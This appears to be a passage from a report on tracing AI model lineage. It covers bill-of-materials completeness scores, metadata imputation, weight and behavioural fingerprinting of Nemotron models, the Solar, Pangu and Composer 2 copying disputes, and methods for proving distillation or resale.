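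### Scoring bills of materials

An AI bill of materials should collect these scattered facts in one place. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much a tool could collect automatically. They started from 2,942,466 Hugging Face models, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran each through a generator from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The generator writes a bill in the CycloneDX format and scores its completeness out of 100. For each of five categories, the score is

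*S* = (fields present / total fields) × *W*

where *W* is the category's maximum. The generator adds the five scores and deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Maximum | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic identity, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
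| Model card contents | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Links to papers, code and downloads | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The average score is about 57 before deductions and 54.31 after them. This overstates how well the bills describe the models, because every bill gets 20 points for items such as a serial number and a format version, which the generator can fill in without any information about the model. No bill scored above 68.7.

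Licences appear in 73% of the bills, training datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and a linked paper in 13.5%. The figure for training datasets is far above the 7.1% in the earlier audit, probably in large part because this sample leaves out models that hardly anyone downloads. Nearly every bill would pass a check for whether the description field is filled, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contain more than placeholder text.

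Some fields, including intended use and information about training, are empty in every bill. The generator probably doesn't extract this information, since Hugging Face's guidance asks publishers to describe intended uses and presumably some of them do. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect the results.

The score has a more basic weakness for tracing lineage, because the published results have no field for a base model. A bill for Wren could therefore match the best score in the sample without mentioning Basalt.

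### Why a bill repeats the card's omissions

The generator fills in the bill's fields from the card and the repository, so the card and the bill count as one source. If Finch left Basalt off the card, the bill will leave Basalt off too.

*ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites a study of another generator, ALOHA, in which 99.18% of the missing data fields were missing either because the card lacked the information or because the generator did not read the section containing it. Better software can fix the unread sections, but only better record-keeping by the publisher can fix the gaps in the card.

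Information missing from a model card may also be in a document the card links to. The OWASP generator found the technical paper for the model OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct and recorded the link, but still marked energy use as missing, although the paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining. Xu and colleagues examined 26 code-writing models and 77 documents for evidence on 20 ethical questions, such as consent, licensing and working conditions. On a scale of 1 to 5, disclosure averaged 1.77 when they read only the cards and 2.82 when they followed the references. These questions are wider than lineage, but a card can easily omit a parent model that the technical paper names.

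Following links can also introduce errors, because a linked document may describe a different model or version. Suppose Finch's card links to Basalt's technical report. A program that doesn't check for this could copy Basalt's training data into Wren's bill as if it were all of Wren's data, leaving out Lectern's answers. The bill would then look more complete but be less accurate. Each entry therefore needs to include its source document and the model version that document describes.

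### Inferred entries

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, SemFin, which predicts missing entries from the names of the settings in a model's configuration file and the tags on its Hugging Face page. Both tend to change when a developer adapts a model. For example, someone who turns a text generator into a classifier often removes settings that control random word choice, such as "temperature", and adds one called "problem_type". SemFin trains classifiers on these patterns to predict five fields: the licence, the reuse method (fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and so on), the task, the model type and the training library.

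Ajibode and colleagues used a tool to infer missing reuse methods and licences, which raised the number of model chains with a traceable series of reuse methods from 31,795 to 131,788. About three quarters of the traceable chains therefore depend on inferred labels. In tests on a collection of 317,133 language models, the tool identified the model type correctly 97.7% of the time and the task 91.3% of the time.

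SemFin can suggest that Wren is a fine-tune, but it relies on declared links to identify the parent. Some of its evidence also comes from publishers, since the tags include their statements about licences and datasets. The answers counted as correct for reuse methods come from keywords such as "merged" or "4bit" in names, tags and cards. High accuracy on that field would therefore mean that SemFin agrees with those keywords, which may be wrong.

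Inferred entries need to be labelled as inferred, because some will be wrong. At 91.3% accuracy, filling in the task for 100,000 models would produce about 8,700 wrong entries, and SemFin always gives an answer, even in doubtful cases that another tool might leave unresolved. Inferring a licence raises a further problem, because a licence is a permission that the rights holder grants. SemFin can predict that Finch would probably have chosen Apache 2.0, but the prediction gives the bank no right to use Wren.

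Unmarked guesses would also contaminate later research. If somebody copied SemFin's output into blank fields on Hugging Face, the next audit would count the guesses as publishers' declarations, and the next classifier might learn from them. A record such as "fine-tune, predicted by SemFin from configuration and tags, June 2026" avoids this and lets Finch correct the entry without seeming to contradict itself.

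### Nemotron and Qwen: documents against fingerprints

None of these audits tests whether the declared parents are the real ones. The study by Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL comes closer by using NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which NVIDIA documents as starting from Qwen weights, Llama weights or NVIDIA's own weights. If the documentation is right and the fingerprints work, the Qwen-based models should resemble Qwen more than the other Nemotron models do.

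Cisco's tool compares weights, using the five signals described earlier. VAIL's software fingerprints a model from its behaviour. It feeds every model the same tokens, records the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and fits a linear approximation to how the model produces those scores. The fingerprint is a list of the sizes of that approximation's *eigenvalues*, numbers that describe how strongly it stretches or shrinks its inputs in particular directions. The companies built their methods independently, and each tested its own.

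For each Nemotron model, the researchers rank all the other models in a catalogue by similarity and count how many of the closest ones, its *neighbourhood*, are Qwen models. The neighbourhood is the closest 100 models in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159 and the closest 15 in Cisco's catalogue of 184, a little over 8% in each case. Because its size is fixed, neither comparison needs a threshold for "related".

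Qwen makes up 14.9% of VAIL's catalogue, so 100 models picked at random would include about 15 from Qwen. The neighbourhoods of the 27 Qwen-based Nemotron models included 28.1 on average. The *enrichment* is the ratio of the two:

28.1% / 14.9% = 1.89

A ratio of 1 means that Qwen models are as common near the Nemotron models as in the whole catalogue. These are the results for both methods, with 95% confidence intervals where the study gives them:

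| Models compared with Qwen | VAIL: number, Qwen share | VAIL: enrichment | Cisco: number, Qwen share | Cisco: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Nemotron | 46, 21.7% | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) | 37, 15.3% | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) |
| Nemotron from Qwen weights | 27, 28.1% | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) | 22, 20.9% | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) |
| Nemotron from NVIDIA's own weights | 10, 20.4% | 1.37 | 9, 11.9% | 0.99 |
| Nemotron from Llama weights | 9, 3.9% | 0.26 | 6, 0.0% | 0.00 |
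| Google | 71, 14.9% | 1.00 (0.88–1.14) | 11, 9.7% | 0.81 (0.40–1.21) |
| Meta | 36, 2.2% | 0.15 (0.06–0.28) | 11, 3.6% | 0.30 (0.00–0.60) |

To get the intervals, the researchers drew models at random from each group 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratio each time. For the Qwen-based group, both intervals are well above 1. For Nemotron as a whole, Cisco's interval just includes 1, so that result could be due to chance. The intervals may also be too narrow, because many of the models are close variants of one another and so are not fully independent.

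Google and Meta models have no documented descent from Qwen weights, so they serve as a comparison. Their ratios are at or below 1, so Qwen's large share of the catalogues does not by itself explain the Nemotron result. The Llama-based Nemotron models are perhaps a better comparison, since NVIDIA released them too. Qwen is rarer among their neighbours than in the catalogue, which suggests that NVIDIA's way of training models does not make them resemble Qwen when they have a different parent.

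Chang and colleagues also tested whether the three groups followed the expected order, with Qwen-based models first, then NVIDIA's own, then Llama-based. They shuffled the group labels 100,000 times and counted how often a shuffle gave at least as strong an ordering as the real labels. The p-values were 0.00002 for VAIL and 0.00001 for Cisco, which correspond to one such shuffle and none. This is strong evidence for the overall order, but much of it comes from the Llama-based group's very low scores, so the test does not show separately that the Qwen-based models differ from NVIDIA's own.

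A Qwen share of 28% may seem low for models that contain Qwen weights, but it is probably due in part to how the study labels neighbours. The study counts a Qwen-based Nemotron model as NVIDIA's when it appears in another model's neighbourhood. Each of the 22 Qwen-based models in Cisco's catalogue has 21 siblings of this kind, and a neighbourhood has only 15 places, so the siblings may be taking places that would otherwise go to Qwen's own models.

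The averages also don't help in judging a single model. In VAIL's results, at least one Nemotron model with documented Qwen weights had no Qwen models among its 100 neighbours, while one built on NVIDIA's own weights had 38. In Cisco's results, the share of neighbours that were Qwen models ranged from 7% to 33% for both the Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own. If the bank tested Wren this way and found that 20% of its neighbours were Qwen models, it would learn very little about Wren's parent.

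### The group where the methods differ

The two methods give different results for the Nemotron models that started from NVIDIA's own weights. These models are no closer to Qwen than the catalogue average when compared by weights (0.99), but somewhat closer when compared by behaviour (1.37).

One explanation is that NVIDIA trained them partly on text from Qwen models. Chang and colleagues note that NVIDIA documents using Qwen to produce synthetic data. Training on such text could make these models answer like Qwen without giving them any of its weights, so only the behavioural test would detect the connection.

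The study cannot confirm this, because the difference might also come from the make-up of the catalogues, the design of the fingerprints or chance. The choice of Nemotron models is an unlikely cause. Cisco's nine NVIDIA-based models are all among VAIL's ten, and even if the tenth had the highest Qwen share in the group, 38%, the other nine would still average about 18%, above the 14.9% baseline. But the other models in the two catalogues differ a great deal, since one catalogue has 184 models and the other has 1,159. Chance is harder to rule out because the Nemotron group is so small, and the study gives no confidence interval for it.

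A developer could test the teacher explanation by training two copies of one base model, the first on text written by Qwen and the second on similar text written by people. The explanation would be much more convincing if only the first copy moved towards Qwen in VAIL's test and neither copy did in Cisco's.

The study also cannot show how well the fingerprints would expose a false record. The groups came from NVIDIA's documents, and the fingerprints agreed with them on average. Cisco points out that the comparison was possible only because NVIDIA had disclosed the models' ancestry. To measure how often the method detects false records, researchers would need models whose true parents they know but whose model cards list the wrong ones.

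### Developers that keep their weights private

All the audits so far cover models that anyone can download, or at least look up. For a closed model like Lectern's, the bank has to rely on what the developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The average score was 40.69, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release.

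The average was 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also apply to particular models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

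A dozen of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including synthetic data, and the main sources of each kind, so this is where a developer would have to name a teacher model. The total score does not show whether it did, so a buyer interested in lineage has to look up the individual answers. The index also measures only whether a company disclosed something, and outsiders often cannot check whether the disclosure is true.

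Companies that release a model's weights do not always disclose much about how they made it. The five companies with downloadable main models scored about 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Alibaba and Meta made the parents of the Nemotron models that did not start from NVIDIA's own weights. A buyer can use NVIDIA's records to trace those models to Qwen or Llama, and can test the link by comparing weights, but may find little about what Alibaba or Meta trained the parent models on.

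## Disputes over who built a model

NVIDIA had already disclosed the parents of its Nemotron models, so Cisco and VAIL only had to check whether their fingerprints agreed with the disclosure. In a dispute, the publisher denies or omits the parent, and someone else has to show that the model came from it. Three disputes about copied weights became public between July 2025 and March 2026. Other accusations concern the use of a model's answers, and in those the accuser usually holds most of the evidence.

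### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

On 1 January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI (Psionic AI in some newspapers), claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government project that required them to train their models from scratch, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The government was about to evaluate the teams and drop one.

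Ko's main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' *LayerNorm* weights. These weights belong to small layers that rescale the numbers passing through them, with one weight per number. Cisco also compares these layers, but only as one of five signals. Upstage also faced claims that it had reused GLM's tokenizer, that its code resembled GLM's, and that it had tampered with a licence notice.

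Upstage replied the next day with a public session in Seoul, streamed on YouTube. According to Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government attended, and Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed them training logs and checkpoints. Kim said the two tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar's 196,000, whereas tokenizers from the same model family usually share more than 70%. Upstage had used some open-source code from Hugging Face to make the model easier to run, and had since updated the wording to credit the source properly.

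Kim correctly argued that the LayerNorm weights of any two language models would score high on cosine similarity, the measure Ko used. Kim compared Ko's finding to noticing that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Kim also noted that these weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because comparing the LayerNorm weights gives no information about the rest.

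LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and often lie in a fairly narrow range. Suppose two unrelated models each have a rescaling layer with just four weights:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Multiplying the corresponding weights and adding the results gives 0.64 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 1.44 = 4.00. Each list has length √4.16 as a vector, so the cosine similarity is 4.00/4.16, or about 0.96, even though a low weight in model A is as likely to be paired with a high weight in model B as with a low one.

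Subtracting each list's average, which is 1, shows this. Model A's list becomes (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and model B's becomes (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2). The products are now 0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and 0.04, which add up to zero. The cosine similarity of two lists after this subtraction is their *Pearson correlation*, *r*, and here it is 0. The 0.96 came entirely from both lists having values near the same positive number.

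In general, for two lists with positive averages,

cos = (1 + *r* *c*₁*c*₂) / √((1 + *c*₁²)(1 + *c*₂²))

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are each list's standard deviation divided by its average. Both are 0.2 in the example. Two lists with exactly opposite patterns (*r* = −1) would still score 0.92, so every possible relationship between the patterns is squeezed into scores between 0.92 and 1. The averages need not match either, because multiplying a whole list by a positive number leaves its cosine similarity unchanged.

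Ko apologised on 3 January, two days after making the accusation. According to Asia Business Daily, Ko explained that the national importance of the model had seemed a reason to alert the public before doing further checks. The repository for the original claim, solar-vs-glm, now has a corrected version, Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which includes comparisons that the original claim needed:

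| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open 100B | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model, has a higher cosine similarity to GLM than Solar does. By Ko's original reasoning, Microsoft would have been more likely to have copied GLM than Solar's developer. Solar's correlation with GLM is no larger than is typical for unrelated random lists of the same length. Each list has 4,096 weights, so that typical size is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016.

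Sionic AI also compared layers in different positions, such as Solar's tenth with GLM's thirtieth. If Upstage had started from GLM, layers in matching positions should resemble each other much more than other pairs do. Matching layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.950 and a correlation of 0.013, compared with 0.940 and 0.011 for the other pairs.

The correction has flaws. It gives the original similarity as 0.99, but newspapers reported 96.8%. Its text gives a range of 0.94 to 0.99 for matching layers, while an appendix gives an average of 0.9497 and a standard deviation of 0.0012. A single layer at 0.99 among 47 would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.006, so the two sets of figures can't both be right. The correlation stays near zero whichever figures are used, so these discrepancies don't support the accusation.

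A bigger limitation is that the only known descendant in the comparison was a light fine-tune. Training changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, but only about 0.1% in its deepest. If a developer retrained GLM much more heavily, the correlation might fall below 1.00. Sionic AI accepts that LayerNorm weights alone cannot show whether one model derives from another, and recommends established fingerprinting methods that use far more of the model.

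The better measurement largely decided the case. Ko's evidence stopped being convincing once an unrelated pair of models scored just as high. Upstage's logs and checkpoints were then positive evidence that it had trained the model itself. They would have been stronger evidence if an examiner had repeated some of the training, but neither newspaper mentions anyone doing so.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

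On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token. HonestAGI believed that Huawei had converted Alibaba's ordinary model into this type and trained it further, a process called *upcycling*. In its technical report, Huawei presented Pangu as its own model and described training it on 13 trillion tokens.

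*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the HonestAGI paper, compared the models' *attention* weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Each layer has four main attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. Like Trace, the test correlates curves that run from the first layer to the last. It uses one curve for each kind of matrix, and each point is the standard deviation of that matrix's weights in one layer.

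The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Using correlation avoids the mistake in the Solar case but has a similar weakness. If the weights of most models become more spread out in deeper layers, their curves will all slope the same way and correlate even when the models are unrelated.

The score of 0.927 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other pairs of models. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. They also checked documented descendants of other models. The most relevant was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from an ordinary Qwen model and whose curves still resembled its parent's. Pangu's score clearly stood out, but twelve models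 make only 66 pairs, many of which share a model. That is too few to show that unrelated models would hardly ever score as high as 0.927.

HonestAGI also cited a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing its weights, and the code's licence may require it to keep the notice.

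Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that it had developed Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had not further trained another company's model. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* notes that Huawei called it the first large model built entirely on those chips, so deriving it from Qwen would also have undermined Huawei's claim about the hardware. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code and said that it had marked the code correctly. This plausibly explains the copyright line but doesn't explain the similar weights.

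Zhang (2025) reports in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, an article for the news site TMTPost, that some commentators thought standard deviations were too crude to show copying. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. The accuser was hard to identify. The paper lists six names, but TMTPost describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. By then the GitHub report was no longer online, though The Decoder found a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for its article *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

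A second test was still possible because both companies had published their weights. In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University applied a different method to them in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*. Each model's embeddings contain one list of numbers per token, and Zhang compared the lists for the 101,486 tokens that the two tokenizers shared.

A copier may have shuffled the positions in these lists to hide their origin, so Ruichong Zhang calculates the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. If the models share weights, the rotation should match each position in one model strongly to just one position in the other. Unrelated models also have a best rotation, but it should look random, matching each position weakly to every position in the other model.

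The test finds the rearrangement of positions that fits the rotation best and adds up the rotation's entries at those places. Call the total *c*. For a random rotation and a rearrangement chosen in advance, *c* would usually be within 1 or 2 of zero. The p-value is at most roughly

*n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

where *n* is the length of each list. The *n*! is a penalty for searching through every possible rearrangement to find the best one. For Pangu and Qwen, *c* was 3,862. The second factor is then about 10^(−3,239,000), and the penalty cancels only some 16,000 of those powers of ten. The reported p-value was 10^(−3,222,373), while the test's threshold for a match is 2 × 10⁻²³. Attention weights and other parts of the two models matched too.

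A probability this small depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Ruichong Zhang warns that, because of rounding errors in the calculation, the true p-value could be much larger, though still highly significant. The method also worked well on other models, which is more reassuring. It detected that Alibaba had made Qwen2.5-7B by training Qwen2-7B further, and it found no link between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

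In another experiment, Ruichong Zhang tested whether similar training data could produce a match by training four small language models, using two datasets and two random seeds. Models with the same data but different seeds did not match. Those with the same seed matched even when their data differed, because they started from identical random weights. Strictly speaking, a match therefore shows only a common starting point. A shared seed would be a far-fetched explanation for a match between two companies' models with different designs, but the experiment shows why Cisco's definition explicitly excludes shared seeds.

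Like other weight tests, this one cannot show which model's weights were copied, so Ruichong Zhang relied on the release dates. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, and Zhang concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

The Pangu case also gives reason to doubt one of Upstage's arguments in the Solar case. The shared tokens make up 66% of Pangu's vocabulary, below the 70% that Kim gave as typical for tokenizers of one family. Anyone who relied on that figure would have classed Pangu's tokenizer as separate and might not have investigated further.

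The choice of weight test matters just as much. One method Sionic AI recommends, REEF, compares the numbers inside two models as they process the same text. When Ruichong Zhang tried it on Llama 3.1 8B and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B, some early layers had similarity scores above 0.8. If Ko had used REEF on Solar without comparison scores from unrelated models, it could have led to another false accusation.

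The published weights are the decisive record here, though they did not lead to an admission. The evidence that the two models share weights is strong because two methods using different parts of the models agree, and the second was far more exact. Huawei answered in July with a statement, whereas Upstage had opened its logs. Huawei could strengthen its denial by showing early checkpoints that start from random weights.

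A reviewer who strictly followed Cisco's rules might still not record a link, because Huawei denies one in its own documents and Chang and colleagues do not accept statistical similarity alone as proof. That caution protects companies like Upstage, but in a case like Pangu it gives the publisher's denial a lot of influence over the result.

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA partly in response to this dispute. They recall that people argued for days about the 0.927 score until somebody compared it with the scores of unrelated pairs, so their tool prints that comparison beside every score. They also word a positive result as "statistically consistent with derivation" instead of accusing anyone. They say that settling disputes like this has depended on someone with the right skills having spare time.

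### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning a base model. Users then found references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and claimed that Cursor had built Composer 2 on one of them.

The references were a useful lead but weak evidence, since a name can come from training text or be left over from a test. Outsiders could not settle the matter by comparing weights, because Cursor sells access to its models without releasing the weights. If Cursor had denied the claim, users would have had to compare Composer's answers with those of Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public.

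eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, and the rest came from Cursor's own training. In a post of 20 March, reproduced by Dataconomy, he gave this as the reason the two models perform so differently on tests. Dataconomy also quotes Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, as saying "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

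On the same day, Moonshot's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. Cursor had obtained the model through Fireworks AI, and the account described Cursor's use of it as part of an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks.

Robinson's figure doesn't change Composer 2's status as a descendant under Cisco's Constitution, but it could matter a lot under the EU rules. If the base accounted for one quarter of the computation and Cursor for three quarters, Cursor used three times as much as the original training took. That is nine times the European Commission's indicative threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model, which is one third of the original model's training computation. Cursor would therefore count as the provider of Composer 2, even though Moonshot built the parent.

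According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Kimi K2.5's licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. BestHub argues that Cursor must be over the limit because it is valued at $29.3 billion, but a valuation doesn't measure users or revenue, so it doesn't establish that Cursor had to display the name.

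Cursor said it complied through its agreement with its partner. That could well be right, because a company can negotiate terms that replace those of a public licence. An outsider would need to see the agreement to know whether Cursor had permission to leave the name out. Moonshot's public support makes a breach less likely, since Moonshot would have had reason to complain about one.

Both companies' admissions settled this case. They are very good evidence about the parent model, because Cursor had little to gain from naming one after the launch and Moonshot confirmed it. They are weaker evidence about the share of computation, because only Cursor could calculate it and the figure made Cursor's own contribution look larger. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from DeepLearning.AI, lists Kimi K2.5 as also the foundation of the next version, Composer 2.5.

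### When the evidence is in the accuser's logs

Solar, Pangu and Composer were all disputes about weights. A company can also use another model by training on its answers, or by passing customers' questions to it and selling the replies. People sometimes call all three "stealing a model", but they leave different evidence:

| Accusation | What outsiders can check | What only the companies hold |
|---|---|---|
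| Copied weights | Both sets of weights, if public | The accused company's checkpoints and training logs |
| Training on another model's answers | Resemblance in behaviour, and any watermark in the answers | The teacher's access logs and the student's training data |
| Resale of another model's answers | The service's replies while the resale is going on | Both companies' server logs |

US accusations of distillation against Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, belong in the second row. The accusers object to breaches of the terms of use, not to distillation itself. Whether distillation also counts as lineage depends on the definition used.

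Weight tests cannot help the accuser here because they do not detect distillation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses this limitation to distinguish distilled models from those that inherit weights. Its test first removes a pattern that ordinary training produces in every model of a certain kind, much as subtracting the average did for Solar. In experiments on small networks and GPT-2, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from both independent and distilled models.

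A test like this could narrow a dispute. Suppose Lectern accused Finch of copying its model. If a trusted examiner compared the two models' weights and found no relationship, ordinary copying would be unlikely, though Finch might still have trained its model on answers from Lectern's model. The test would work only if the two models had compatible designs.

Lectern's best evidence would be its access logs, which record the account behind each request, the time, the question and the answer. Suppose they record one account asking 200,000 questions about insurance in nine days, an odd pattern for a human customer. Lectern would still have to establish that Finch controlled the account, kept the answers and trained on them. The logs would mainly help establish who controlled the account.

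Finch could reply that the account belonged to a reseller, that it was only comparing Lectern's model with its own, or that it trained on a public dataset to which someone else had uploaded Lectern's answers. An outsider who sees only a summary of the logs cannot rule out these explanations or be sure that Lectern has left nothing out. Lectern has a reason to withhold the raw logs, because they contain customers' private questions and could reveal how it detects misuse.

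An independent examiner with access to both sides could do better. Lectern would hash every answer it sent to the account, Finch would hash every item in its training data, and the examiner would count the hashes in both lists. Long answers from a language model rarely repeat word for word, so 150,000 matches would be close to conclusive. A count of zero would be much weaker evidence that Finch hadn't used the answers, since changing one comma in an answer changes its hash. The examiner would also have to verify that Finch had handed over the data it really used, perhaps by repeating part of the training.

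Resemblance in behaviour is easier for outsiders to study, but hard to interpret. A dispute in June 2024 involved an unusually good clue to a model's origin. Ruichong Zhang recounts that a model called Llama3-V could match rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, to modern characters in the way that an earlier model from the MiniCPM family had learned to do. Few developers would have such training data, so coincidence was unlikely.

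Even a clue this strong doesn't establish by itself which row of the table applies. A model might learn the inscriptions from copied weights, another model's answers, or the same private dataset. Accounts also disagree about the parent model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V as substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, while Ruichong Zhang names MiniCPM-o 2.6 as the parent, although the complaint cited in Zhang's paper concerns MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

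Resale is different because it may involve no training, and the reseller need not have copied or imitated another model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that user requests had been routed to its model, Claude. If a reseller also has its own model, that model's card could be accurate even though customers who read it get their answers from a different model.

Suppose Lectern suspects that Harbour, which claims to run Wren, is secretly sending some questions to Lectern's model. Lectern's logs might show a stream of insurance questions from an unknown account, but Harbour could deny that the account was its own. A third party could test the accusation as follows:

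1. It invents 40 phrases of six random words and publishes a hash of the list, without revealing the phrases.
2. It picks 20 of them at random and includes each in an ordinary question to Harbour. It keeps the other 20 to itself.
3. Lectern searches its logs and hands over every unusual phrase of this form that it has received.
4. The third party reveals the list and counts the matches.

If Lectern produces 18 of the 20 phrases that went to Harbour and none of the others, the questions must have reached Lectern, because it could not have guessed them. It is still unclear how they got there, since a Harbour contractor might have forwarded them without Harbour's knowledge. Lectern doesn't have to reveal any other customer's questions.

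A negative result is less informative. If Harbour forwarded a random one in ten questions to Lectern, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 phrases reached Lectern. With 44 phrases, the chance would fall to 1%. Harbour could also reword each question before forwarding it, or stop forwarding questions as soon as it heard about the accusation. The test therefore must be run in secret, while the resale is still going on, and it needs the accusing company's help.
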